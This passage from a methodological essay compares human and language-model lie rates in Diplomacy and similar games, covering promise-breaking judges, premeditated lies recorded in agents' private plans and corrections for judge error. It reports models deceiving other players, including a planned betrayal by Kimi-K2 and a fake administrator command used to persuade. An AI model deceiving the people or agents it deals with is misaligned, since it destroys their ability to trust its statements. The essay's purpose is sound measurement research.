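| Qwen3 | 34.1% | 25.3% | 62.3% | 74.4% | about 44% |
| Mistral-Small | 28.7% | 23.2% | 78.1% | 76.0% | about 46% |
| Kimi-K2 | 49.3% | 29.9% | 61.6% | 71.8% | 51.2% |

The overall figures for Qwen3 and Mistral-Small are estimates based on each model's rate for each type of promise and its mix of types. This mix affects some comparisons. Nearly half of Kimi-K2's promises were about joint attacks, which every model often failed to carry out. If every model had made equal numbers of each type of promise, Kimi-K2 would have broken 53% and Mistral-Small 52%, narrowing the gap between them from five points to about one. Gemini 2.5 Flash would still have the lowest rate, at 39%.

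According to the paper, the models keep the promises that are easy to keep and break those that would limit their freedom, so they seem to take into account how keeping a promise would hurt their strategy. A simpler explanation is that a player can keep a promise of neutrality by doing nothing, while a promise of support requires one particular order in the correct notation.

The harness, the software that runs the game for the models, makes that order hard to write. Its instructions, as published in an earlier version of *Democratizing Diplomacy*, list the ways a player's units can support each other but not the ways they can support an ally's units, so the model has to work those out from the map. When it writes its orders, the model can reread only its own summary of the negotiation. In the benchmark games, the game engine rejected between 6% and 14% of models' orders as invalid.

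The second judge counts a failure to act as a broken promise, so a support order that a model forgot or wrote incorrectly counts as betrayal. Some of the 66% to 76% of support promises that models broke must be such mistakes, but the paper doesn't report how many. The harness already prompts each model to record in its summary which moves it has agreed to and whether it intends to carry them out, which could help separate mistakes from lies. A broken promise is probably an error or a change of mind if the model recorded that it would keep it, and much more like a lie if the model recorded that it planned to break it.

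The judge's instructions also define promises broadly, to include phrases such as "Let's..." and "We should..." as well as vague and conditional commitments. To check the judge's reliability, the researchers ran GPT-4o on 50 messages at three levels of randomness, and the three versions agreed 84% of the time. Their kappa, which adjusts for chance, was 0.5, which implies that chance alone would have produced 68% agreement. This tests whether GPT-4o agrees with itself. Comparing its judgments with those of expert human players would be a better test of its accuracy.

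### A betrayal the promise check can miss

The measure can also miss planned betrayals. In one game described in *Democratizing Diplomacy*, Kimi-K2, playing France, threatened Italy in the autumn of 1906 and said that if Italy withdrew two armies, France would move an army to Tuscany and discuss a demilitarised zone in the Alps. Italy complied, but France invaded in the spring of 1908, after noting in its private diary that moving the army in Tuscany to Rome would disrupt Italy's holdings.

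The judge checks only the orders immediately after a promise, so it would not connect the invasion with what France said in 1906. France also had an army in Tuscany by 1908, as promised, so the method could record that promise as kept, even though it counts a badly written support order as betrayal.

The closest human figure comes from the games with Cicero, where 1.5% of messages between people contained a broken commitment. That figure uses a much stricter definition of a promise, and none of the human figures for Diplomacy gives the percentage of promises that were broken.

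*Democratizing Diplomacy* also includes a rough measure of whether lies work. The researchers set up a position in which every other country rated Turkey as an enemy, then told the model playing Turkey to win them over by a particular method. Lying succeeded 11% of the time, compared with 31% for a message posing as a compulsory command from an administrator. Success meant that another country stopped rating Turkey as an enemy, which doesn't show that it believed any particular statement. Mistral-Small played all the other countries, so the results depend on how easily one small model can be persuaded. The human corpora have no closely matching measure, since their receivers judged individual messages.

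### Comparing announcements with actions

In games with a fixed announcement stage, researchers don't have to find promises in free text. For *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (April 2026), Shi and colleagues gave each model an announcement and asked what it would actually do. The average lie rate was 56.6%, and rates for individual models ranged from 29.4% for Qwen3-30B to 68.2% for Gemini 3 Flash.

The design itself determines what a model scores if it takes no notice of its announcement. The researchers paired every possible announcement by the model with the possible announcements by the others, so each action appeared equally often as the model's supposed promise. Three of the games have two possible actions, and three have six. A model that ignores its announcement will depart from it half of the time in the first three games and five times out of six in the others. On average, its "lie rate"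 is

(3 × 1/2 + 3 × 5/6) / 6 = 2/3, or 66.7%.

GPT-5-mini scored exactly 66.7% with three, four and five players. The payoffs in these games don't depend on what a player announced, and the instructions tell the model to maximise its payout, so we would expect this score from a model that follows the instructions and treats its announcement as irrelevant. This fits the researchers' finding that most departures showed little sign of awareness that a promise was at stake.

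We can use the 66.7% rate to estimate how much the announcements influenced the other models. Suppose a model keeps its announcement in a share *w* of scenarios because of having announced it, and ignores it in the rest. It will then break its announcement in (1 − *w*) × 66.7% of scenarios. The average rate of 56.6% gives a *w* of about 15%, and Qwen3-30B's rate gives about 56%. This is a simplification, since a model might also avoid its announcement on purpose, as Gemini 3 Flash may occasionally have done.

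Qwen3-30B's low lie rate isn't clear evidence of honesty either. The model gave the same answer all five times in only 22% of scenarios, the lowest share of any model. It also missed more chances than any other model to gain without hurting the group. Its low rate may reflect a tendency to keep its word, or it may have repeated the announced action because that was easier than working out a better one.

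### Permission and the kinds of broken declaration

*Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?*, a June 2026 paper, studied twenty copies of GPT-5-mini in a sustainability game where they managed resources and could attack a neighbour each turn. Each agent declared whom, if anyone, it would attack on the next turn, which gave about 18,700 pairs of declarations and actions.

Agents broke 65% of their declarations when given a passage saying that lying was allowed, and 44% when the researchers left that passage out. The researchers did not explicitly ban lying in the second case, and a ban might produce a lower rate.

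The researchers distinguish three kinds of broken declaration. In a bluff, the agent threatens an attack and doesn't attack anyone. In a diversion, it attacks someone other than the announced target. In a backstab, it declares peace and then attacks. The figures for bluffs follow approximately from the others:

| Kind of broken declaration | Nothing said about lying | Lying permitted |
|---|---|---|
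| Bluff | about 26% | about 30% |
| Diversion | 17% | 34% |
| Backstab | 0.4% to 2% | 0.4% to 2% |
| All | 44% | 65% |

Permission mainly increased diversions. Bluffs make up more than half of the broken declarations in the first column, but they are the weakest evidence of lying. An agent may sincerely plan an attack and then call it off because its target has built up an army, or switch targets because another agent got there first. Comparing words with actions can't separate these cases from deliberate deception.

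Backstabs, or broken promises of peace, are closest to the betrayals that Diplomacy players fear. They were at most 2% of declarations, so counting only backstabs would reduce the headline rate from 44% to that level. The researchers suggest that fear of retaliation may explain why the agents rarely backstabbed. Backstabs must be a larger share of peaceful declarations than of all declarations, but we can't calculate that share from the published figures.

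Both studies tested GPT-5-mini. It scored 66.7% with announcements assigned by researchers and 44% with its own declarations when nobody mentioned lying. The games differ in many other ways, so the gap can't be attributed only to who wrote the statements.

### Recording the plan before the announcement

A mismatch between words and actions is better evidence of lying if the speaker had already planned the action when announcing something else. In *When Agents Lie*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) therefore had each agent first write down privately what it intended to do and what it planned to announce. The agents then made their announcements one after another, and finally chose their actions. Groups of five played the same six games as in the April study, for ten rounds.

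The researchers generally count a breach as premeditated if the agent's announcement differs from its plan and its action differs from the announcement. They call the breach impulsive if the announcement matched the plan but the agent then did something else. This distinguishes a lie from a change of mind, which comparing promises with orders can't do.

In groups made up of copies of one model, the share of broken announcements varied enormously by game:

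| Model | Lowest rate | Highest rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 15.3% (group reward depends on the lowest effort) | 96.7% (diners split a bill) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0% (group reward depends on the lowest effort) | 61.9% (one player must volunteer) |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 10.2% (fishing) | 98.6% (a bar is fun only if it isn't crowded) |

The reported lie rate of zero for Claude Opus 4.6 is doubtful. The paper describes 1,000 honest decisions in that game, but also says all three models became more honest over the ten rounds, which is impossible for a model that never broke an announcement.

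Similar rates can also come from opposite behaviour. In the diners' game, each player orders a cheap or an expensive meal and everyone splits the bill equally. GPT-5.2 and Llama 4 Maverick both broke more than 96% of their announcements. But the GPT-5.2 agents ended up ordering the expensive meal, which left everyone with a payoff of 2, while the Llama agents announced the expensive meal and then ordered the cheap one, which left everyone with nearly 3. Judged by lie rate alone, the two groups look equally untrustworthy, even though the Llama agents treated each other better than they had announced.

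Most broken announcements were premeditated, including over 90% of those in the games where agents broke the most. GPT-5.2 was an exception in the volunteering game, where its plans predicted only 4.5% of its breaches. Agents in that game heard the others' announcements before acting, so one that had sincerely offered to volunteer may have backed out after another agent also offered.

The private plan is better evidence than a label the model writes afterwards, because the model writes the plan before acting and usually follows it. But the plan is still text the model generated on request, which is why Shi and colleagues call the result self-reported premeditation. The request may also influence the answer, because asking separately for an intended action and a planned announcement suggests to the model that the two can differ.

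### Does repetition make models more honest?

Agents often became more reliable once they had seen the results of a round. In the diners' game, Claude Opus 4.6 broke every announcement in the first round, 6% in the second, and between 12% and 28% in each later round. In a game where players contribute to a shared fund, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 both broke at least 97% of their announcements at the start and fewer than 10% by the last rounds.

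This isn't universal. GPT-5.2's rate of broken announcements rose over time from 10% to over 30% in the volunteering game and stayed above 90% in the diners' game. But the April study had only one round, so it may have measured some models in some games at their least reliable. Diplomacy players deal with the same six people for the whole game, so later rounds of a repeated game are a fairer comparison than a single round among strangers.

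Repetition also affects whether a broken announcement deceives anyone. After each round, the agents rated their trust in one another from 1 to 5. Among the GPT-5.2 agents in the diners' game, trust stayed at about 1, so they probably didn't expect anyone to order what they had announced. By this measure they broke nearly all their commitments, but they may have created few false beliefs. According to the conference summary by Shi and colleagues, mixed groups could be more dangerous, because some models treated announcements as binding while others didn't, which led to payoff gaps of up to five points.

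### The AI measures and their human counterparts

The studies differ in what they count and in who decides that something was a lie:

| Study | Unit | Denominator | Who or what labels it | Permission to lie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diplomacy corpus (people) | Message | All messages | The sender | Yes, by the rules |
| Agarwal and colleagues | Statement | All public statements | The speaker | Werewolves must mislead, villagers should be transparent |
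| *Democratizing Diplomacy* | Promise | Promises that GPT-4o selects | GPT-4o, from the next orders | Not mentioned in the published instructions |
| Shi and colleagues (one round) | Assigned announcement | All scenarios | A comparison with the action | Not mentioned |
| *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* | Declaration about an attack | All declarations | A comparison with the action | Not mentioned, or explicit |
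| Shi and colleagues (ten rounds) | The agent's own announcement | All announcements | A comparison with the plan and the action | Announcements are not binding |

The nearest human figures are often not very near:

| AI rate | Nearest human figure | Main obstacle to comparing them |
|---|---|---|
| 31% to 73% of statements or turns (Werewolf self-labels) | 4.9% of Diplomacy messages | The game assigns deceptive roles, and the label includes any omission |
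| 35% to 51% of promises | 1.5% of messages between people contained a broken commitment | One is a share of promises, the other of messages |
| 56.6% of assigned announcements | 17% to 52% of senders lied in Gneezy's game | The human senders chose their own messages |
| 44% or 65% of declarations | None | No people played the game |
| 0% to 98.6% of the agents' own announcements | None | No people played the games with a recorded plan |

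The planned moves that people recorded in the Cicero games could fill part of this gap, but the researchers didn't use them to find out which promises people already meant to break.

### Why 56.6% and 5% can't be set side by side

Suppose a player lies only by announcing moves he doesn't intend to make. If 8.7% of his messages announce a move and 56.6% of those announcements are lies, then 4.9% of all his messages are lies (0.087 × 0.566). His lie rate would match the models' average when measured per announcement and the Diplomacy players' average when measured per message.

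We can also start from the Diplomacy data, where lies about moves are less than 1.7% of all messages. How often players lied when they announced a move depends on how many of their messages did so:

| Share of messages that announce the sender's move | Upper limit on the share of announcements that are lies |
|---|---|
| 3% | 57% |
| 10% | 17% |
| 25% | 7% |

We don't know how often Diplomacy players lied about their moves, so we can't say whether they did so much less often than the models broke their announcements, or about as often.

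Counting the announcements in Diplomacy would still not make the two figures comparable, because the players chose when to make them. A player who plans to attack an ally can talk about a third country, answer vaguely or say nothing. Honest players therefore make most of the clear announcements, which lowers the rate of false ones. The models in the April study did not have this choice, because every scenario began with an announcement already made in their name.

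The April study also counts every departure from an announcement, while a Diplomacy player's truthful label stands even if he later abandons the promise.

### No shared labels yet

There appears to be no published study in which people and language models play the same game and both label their own statements as true or deceptive. People and an AI played together in the Cicero games, but only the people labelled their messages. The Mafia comparison between people and GPT-4o agents measured how easily another model could identify the mafiosi, not how often the mafiosi lied.

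The studies that report a lie rate per statement, promise or announcement also leave out the newest models. The most recent ones they tested are GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, whose developers have since released successors. *Four Bridges* tested later models, but it scores whole runs rather than single statements.

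## How can human and AI lie rates be compared fairly?

A fair comparison needs a human rate and an AI rate that count the same thing under the same conditions, plus the error rates of the counting method. No published study provides all of this for lies. The closest data come from games between people and Cicero and cover broken commitments, so we can use them to work through most of the steps with real numbers.

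### Which conditions have to match?

The best available pair is the rate at which people broke commitments to other people and the rate at which Cicero did so in the same 24 games. Wongkamjan and colleagues give enough detail to check each condition:

| Condition | People and Cicero | Matched? |
|---|---|---|
| Unit | Messages sent to people | Yes, though Cicero sent more of them |
| Definition | A promised order is missing from the final orders, according to the same parser | Yes |
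| Incentives | People wanted to win and earned at least $70 a game; Cicero's planner looked for moves with a high expected score | Roughly |
| Game length | Usually 14 turns with ten minutes of negotiation each | Yes |
| Knowledge of who is a machine | People knew a bot was playing and guessed which players it controlled | No equivalent for Cicero |

Comparing only messages sent to people keeps the receivers the same for human and AI senders. People's messages to Cicero would be a poor match because people lied to it more often than to each other.

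Incentives are harder to match for a general-purpose language model. The model should play a full game with the same partners, so that it can lose an ally by lying, as a person can. It should also be free to lie under the rules, but get no further encouragement to deceive.

Some published comparisons use rates that define lying differently. *Should I Trust You?* compares the 41.3% of messages that a language model flagged as deceptive in one set of Diplomacy games with the 5% that people marked as lies in the 2020 corpus. The 41.3% comes from a model's classification of other players' messages, while the 5% comes from senders' reports about their own. To turn the model's figure into a lie rate, we need to know how often the model is wrong.

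### Correcting for a judge's errors

The formula that linked receivers' suspicions to the lie rate works for any judge, whether a person or a program. With recall *r*, false positive rate *f* and lie rate *p*, the judge flags a share *s* of all messages:

*s* = *f* + *p* × (*r* − *f*), so *p* = (*s* − *f*) / (*r* − *f*)

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for imperfect tests in general. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to language models that grade other models' answers.

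For example, a judge that flags 90% of lies and 10% of truthful messages would be very good by the standards of lie detection. If 5% of messages are lies, it flags 14% of all messages (0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 95%), almost three times the true rate. The correction recovers the true rate, since (0.14 − 0.10) / (0.90 − 0.10) = 5%.

Lee and colleagues show that the raw rate is too high whenever the true rate is below *f* / (*f* + 1 − *r*), which is 50% for this judge. Lies in Diplomacy are far rarer than that, so the uncorrected rate will usually overstate how common they are.

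The correction needs labelled messages to estimate *r* and *f*. When lies are rare, most of the labelled messages should be truthful ones, because a small error in *f* affects nearly every message. Lee and colleagues' variance formula implies that estimating a 5% lie rate to within one percentage point with the judge above would take about 4,900 labelled truthful messages, even if the judge's recall were known exactly and there were unlimited messages to judge.

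The correction also becomes unstable as *r* − *f* approaches zero, because dividing by a small number magnifies errors in *s* and *f*. When *r* = *f*, the judge flags lies and truths equally often, so the lie rate can't be estimated from its flags.

### The Llama judge gives a negative lie rate

The judge that flagged 41.3% of messages was Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta. For each message, the researchers gave it the board, the conversation so far and the orders Cicero would predict for the sender without reading any messages. Llama then labeled the message "truthful" or "deceptive".

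The researchers first tested it on 1,000 messages from the 2020 corpus, 80 of which were lies. According to the paper's third version, from June 2025, the judge flagged 45.5% of the messages, and 412 of those flags were wrong. The full table is therefore:

| | Judge flags the message | Judge passes the message | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sender is lying | 43 | 37 | 80 |
| Sender is truthful | 412 | 508 | 920 |
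| Total | 455 | 545 | 1,000 |

This gives a recall of 43 / 80 = 0.54 and a false positive rate of 412 / 920 = 0.45. The paper reports a recall of 0.551, which would fit 43 out of 78 lies, so two lies may not have been scored.

The 41.3% comes from a second test, on games that Meta had collected and in which nobody had labelled the lies. Applying the correction to these games gives

*p* = (0.413 − 0.448) / (0.538 − 0.448) = −39%

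With the published recall, the estimated lie rate is −34%, which is impossible. Given its error rates, this judge should flag 44.8% of messages if none are lies and 53.8% if all are, so the 41.3% it flagged is below the range it could produce.

The false positive rate was probably lower in Meta's games. If 5% of those messages were lies and the judge's recall was unchanged, a false positive rate of 40.6% would explain the result. A difference of about four points in the false positive rate therefore changes the estimated lie rate by 44 points.

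One possible reason for the difference is that Meta's games include messages from Cicero, which may contradict Cicero's predicted orders less often than people's messages do. The researchers found that the judge relied heavily on those predictions. In one false alarm, France truthfully said he was supporting a move, but the judge misread a predicted order for an army to hold in Munich as an attack on Germany. The paper doesn't separate the flags by sender, so it doesn't show whether Cicero's messages were flagged less often.

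Even on the labelled messages, this judge barely distinguished lies from truths, so it can't measure how often anyone lies. Its recall was nine percentage points higher than its false positive rate, with a 95% confidence interval for the difference from about −2 to 20.

Researchers sometimes replace a negative corrected rate with zero. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) does this for a judge that decides whether two reviewers made similar points. That judge had a recall of 87% and a false positive rate of about 3%, so a rate just below zero plausibly means that similar pairs are rare. Doing the same with the Llama judge would turn a failed measurement into a finding that Diplomacy players never lie. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a similar failure in a customer-transaction system. The judge flagged nothing in one batch, so the correction gave zero or less, but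 human reviewers had confirmed 23 defects.

### A plausible raw rate can be just as uninformative

The researchers also tried a stricter procedure with the same Llama model. It compared the orders a sender proposed with those Cicero predicted, and flagged the message if at least as many disagreed as agreed. This version flagged 6.6% of the messages in Meta's games, which looks close to the human 5%.

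Judging by its scores on the labelled messages, the model caught five lies and wrongly flagged 29 truthful messages, a recall of about 6% and a false positive rate of about 3%. Correcting for these error rates puts the lie rate in Meta's games above 100%. The same model therefore gives a negative lie rate with one procedure and an impossibly high one with the other, and neither problem can be seen from the raw figure of 6.6%.

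### A detector for offers that are too good to be true

*Should I Trust You?* proposes a better detector, called CTRL-D, which uses Cicero's estimates of how well each player will do. Suppose a sender asks a receiver to change his orders from *x* to *x*′ and promises to play *y*′, but may play *y* instead. Let *R* and *S* be the receiver's and the sender's expected future rewards, given the receiver's orders and then the sender's. CTRL-D calculates three quantities:

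- **Bait** = *R*(*x*′, *y*′) − *R*(*x*, *y*′), which is what the receiver gains by agreeing if the sender keeps the promise.
- **Switch** = *R*(*x*′, *y*′) − *R*(*x*′, *y*), which is what the receiver loses if the sender breaks it.
- **Edge** = *S*(*x*′, *y*) − *S*(*x*, *y*), which is what the sender gains if the receiver falls for it.

A small neural network combines these values with the message's text. In one case, Austria offered to support another player's move into Kiel in exchange for support into Bulgaria. Austria had marked the message as a lie and did not give the support. CTRL-D flagged the message.

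CTRL-D flagged only 20 of the 1,000 labelled messages, and 19 were lies. Its one false alarm was an offer that Germany honoured despite being able to gain by betraying Russia. It missed 61 lies, including 41 in which it found no proposal to evaluate. It is a cautious detector, with 95% precision and 24% recall.

CTRL-D flagged 1.4% of messages in Meta's games, which gives a lie rate of about 5.5% after the correction. Human reviewers also checked these flags and found 72.7% of them right, which allows a second estimate. Correctly flagged lies made up about 1.0% of all messages (1.4% × 0.727). If CTRL-D caught 24% of all lies, the lie rate was about 4.3%.

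Both estimates are close to the human 5%, but they are weak evidence that the players in Meta's games lied about that often:

- With only 80 labelled lies, the recall could be anywhere from about 16% to 34%. That alone stretches the second estimate from 3% to 6%.
- The reviewers compared promises with final orders, while the recall of 24% comes from senders' own labels, which cover many other kinds of lie.
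- The training and test messages came from the same twelve games, and the paper doesn't mention keeping whole games apart. CTRL-D may have learned the habits of particular players, which would make its scores on the labelled messages too good.
- Meta's games mix messages from people and from Cicero, so the result isn't a lie rate for either.

The last problem would be easy to fix by reporting the flags separately for each kind of sender.

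### Correcting the Cicero figures

The parser that found broken commitments in the human–Cicero games also makes mistakes. Wongkamjan and colleagues had experts read 4,792 messages and compared their judgements with the parser's. The parser flagged 39 messages, and the experts agreed with 20 of the flags (a precision of 0.51). The experts also found eight broken commitments that the parser had missed, so its recall was 20 / 28, or 0.71.

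We can correct the raw rate by multiplying it by the precision, which removes the false alarms, and dividing by the recall, which adds back the missed cases. This gives about 1.1% for people's messages to each other (1.5% × 0.51 / 0.71) and about 0.55% for Cicero's messages to people (0.76% × 0.51 / 0.71).

This calculation multiplies both rates by the same number, so it can't change the ratio between them. Using the same number is valid only if the parser is equally precise for people and for Cicero, and precision depends on how common broken commitments are. If people break more commitments than Cicero does, a flag on a person's message is more likely to be right than a flag on one of Cicero's.

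The formula used for the Llama judge allows for this. The parser wrongly flagged 19 of the 4,764 messages that the experts passed, a false positive rate of 0.4%. The results are:

| Messages to people from | Raw rate | Using precision and recall | Using recall and false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 1.5% | 1.1% | 1.6% |
| Cicero | 0.76% | 0.55% | 0.5% |
| Ratio | 2.0 | 2.0 | 3.1 |

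Under the second method, people broke commitments about three times as often per message as Cicero did, instead of twice as often. That method is better when the parser's recall and false positive rate are the same for people and Cicero. We can't check whether they are, because the published table combines messages from both.

The difference between the measured lie rates of people and Cicero may come from parser errors. The parser sometimes outputs a made-up move when a player answers a proposal with "Sure" or "Yes, I agree". If people write such replies more often than Cicero does, the parser will wrongly count them as lying more often. False positive rates of 1.2% for people and 0.4% for Cicero would explain the whole difference.

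The corrected rates also depend on the experts' view of deception. Experts recognised only three of the 75 lies that senders had marked in another sample. The correction therefore estimates how many broken commitments experts would find, which may differ greatly from how often players meant to deceive.

### What if a judge reads people and machines differently?

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, studies what happens when researchers measure a judge's errors once and apply them to two different models. If the judge's errors really are the same for both, the false positive rate cancels out of the difference between them:

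*p*₁ − *p*₂ = (*s*₁ − *s*₂) / (*r* − *f*)

If they aren't, the mismatch adds error to the result, and dividing by *r* − *f* magnifies that error. In Fiedler's simulations, a large enough mismatch made the corrected comparison worse than the raw one.

He also tested judges on exam questions. When one judge graded biology answers, the gap between its recall and its false positive rate was 0.38 for one model's answers and 0.09 for another's. In one comparison, the shared correction ranked the wrong model higher with high confidence.

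A person and a language model differ in writing style far more than two language models do. In the Mafia comparison, the agents' messages averaged 110 words, while people's messages averaged six. A judge tested only on human lies may therefore make different mistakes on a model's messages, so researchers should measure its errors separately on human and model messages.

Comparing the rates fairly is difficult because nobody has reliable lie labels for AI messages. Researchers could start with claims that the game program can check, such as a Werewolf player's claim about his own role. They could also give a model a fixed plan, have it write one true and one false message about that plan, and see which the judge flags. But the false messages would be lies told on instruction, so they would have the same drawback as the lies in the Columbia interviews.

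The error rates also need to be measured in the same unit as the rate they correct. *Catching One in Five* warns against correcting a rate per turn with a recall measured on whole patterns of failure. In Diplomacy, a recall measured per deception can't correct a lie rate per message, because one deception can span several messages.

### Count games, not messages

Messages from the same game aren't independent, and this clustering multiplies the variance of a rate by roughly

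*D* = 1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*

where *m* is the number of messages per game and *ρ* is the correlation between messages from the same game.

The 2020 corpus has about 1,440 messages per game. If *ρ* is 0.01, *D* is about 15, and the 17,289 messages provide only as much information as about 1,100 independent ones. The 95% confidence interval for the overall lie rate then runs from about 3.6% to 6.1%, instead of from 4.5% to 5.2%. Even a correlation this small means that lie rates typically vary by about two percentage points between games, which is plausible given the gap between the training games and the test games.

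Clustering matters for the Cicero comparison too. The raw difference between people and Cicero is 0.78 percentage points. If all messages were independent, its 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.2 to 1.3 points. If clustering doubled the variance, the interval would reach zero. With about 95 messages between people in each game, a *ρ* of about 0.01 would double the variance.

People and Cicero played in the same games. If everyone lied more in some games than in others, comparing the two within each game would remove part of that variation and make the difference in their lie rates more certain. The published totals don't allow this, because Wongkamjan and colleagues show the spread across the 24 games as error bars on a chart but give no counts for each game.

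With those counts, researchers could use a method called the cluster bootstrap. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* applies it to reviews of 82 papers, and it would carry over to Diplomacy as follows:

1. Draw 24 games at random from the 24, so that some appear twice and others not at all. Keep all the messages from each game together.
2. Calculate the raw rates for people and for Cicero in the games drawn.
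3. Draw new values for the parser's recall and false positive rate, to reflect the limited number of messages the experts checked.
4. Apply the correction and record the difference.
5. Repeat this 10,000 times and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the differences.

The third step matters because the parser's recall was estimated from only 28 cases and could be anywhere from about 53% to 85%. Its false positive rate was estimated from 19 false alarms, and uncertainty in that rate alone would put Cicero's corrected rate between about 0.2% and 0.7%.

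Running more AI games can't make up for a shortage of human ones. A laboratory can have a model play a thousand games overnight, but the human lie rate will still come from twelve games.

### Putting a model in a human player's seat

In the comparisons so far, people and machines faced different situations. *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy* (Li, Ng and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by taking 1,000 rounds of negotiation from online games between people and having a language model write a reply in one player's place. The model saw the board and answered the partner's last message, so the researchers could compare its reply with what people wrote in the same rounds.

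The researchers used a judge model to mark whether each message used any of eight tactics, such as discussing moves, building rapport, apologising or paying compliments, but they didn't measure lying. They divided the marks by the number of sentences, since longer messages have room for more tactics, and averaged them into a profile for each model and for the people. They resampled the rounds 1,000 times to estimate the uncertainty.

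Of the three models tested, Magistral, a 24-billion-parameter model, was closest to the human profile, and a Llama model trained to imitate the reasoning of DeepSeek's R1 was furthest from it. Training on 18,420 human messages from successful rounds brought all three closer to it.

The design has the weakness Fiedler describes. Li and colleagues checked their judge against three experts on 128 messages, all written by people. If the judge recognises an apology or a compliment more easily in a model's prose, some of the measured gap between models and people comes from the judge.

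Researchers could adapt the design to lies by using the 2020 corpus, where the human messages already have labels:

1. Choose points at which a player was about to send a message, and hide that message.
2. Give the model the same board and all of that player's earlier conversations.
3. Have the model record its planned orders privately and then write its message.
4. Have it mark the message as truthful or deceptive, using the definition the human players had.
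5. Compare its labels with the hidden human ones, and check its claims about moves against its recorded plan.

Each chosen point yields one human message and one model message, so the two lie rates would have the same denominator. The model then couldn't look more dishonest just because its messages contained less small talk.

Randomly chosen points would include few human lies. It would be more efficient to use all 842 points where people lied and a similar number where they didn't, then weight the results by how common each kind of point is. Suppose a model lied at 30% of the points where people had lied and at 8% of the others. Its overall lie rate would be 0.049 × 30% + 0.951 × 8%, or about 9%. The two figures would also show whether the model lies in the same situations as people.

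Message length affects the share of messages that count as lies. A model that writes a hundred words where a person writes ten has more chances to include a falsehood, and one falsehood makes the whole message a lie. Researchers could limit the length of the model's messages, or treat everything a person wrote before the partner's next reply as one message.

A harder problem is that the model inherits a history it didn't create. If the human playing Italy has spent three game years pretending to be Germany's friend, a model that takes over has to continue the pretence or confess, even though it might never have started the pretence itself. The inherited pretence resembles the assigned announcements in the April 2026 study by Shi and colleagues, and it could push the model's lie rate towards the human one. Using only points in the game before the player's first lie to that partner would reduce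 the problem but leave out most of the lies.

A single reply also has no consequences for the model, while the human player's reply affected the rest of his game. If the model kept playing, its replies would have consequences too, but its game would soon diverge from the human one. The matched design is therefore best for comparing how people and models respond to the same situation, and complete games are better for comparing how often they lie overall.

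### Could the models have read the corpus?

The 2020 corpus has been on GitHub for years, and its labels are in the same files as the messages. A language model may have been trained on both, which could distort the comparison.

If a judge has memorized the corpus labels, it will seem more accurate on the corpus than it is on new messages. The correction would then use too high a recall and too low a false positive rate, and would give the wrong lie rate for any other game. The Llama judge shows little sign of memorization, since it flagged 412 truthful messages as lies, but a larger and newer model might have memorized more.

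A model that takes over a human player's position might also reproduce that player's next message from its training data, including any lie. Its lie rate would then resemble the human rate, even if it would lie more or less often in an unfamiliar game. The risk is higher for Italy's conversation with Germany because it opens a well-known paper.

Training data makes the comparison unfair only if the model has memorized particular conversations or labels from the corpus. General knowledge of Diplomacy is not a problem, because although models were presumably trained on strategy articles that recommend a well-timed betrayal, many of the people in the corpus have presumably read such articles too.

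Researchers can test whether a model was trained on the corpus by giving it the first half of a message and seeing whether it completes the rest word for word. A failure wouldn't prove that the message was missing from the training data, since text can influence a model that can't reproduce it. Researchers could also change the countries' names and reword the messages, then check whether the judge's accuracy or the player's lie rate changes.

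Unpublished games are safer because a model is less likely to have read them in bulk. *Should I Trust You?* uses Meta's 40,000 games, which were obtained by permission, but these have no sender labels. New games with sender labels would solve the problem if researchers kept the transcripts private until they had tested the models.
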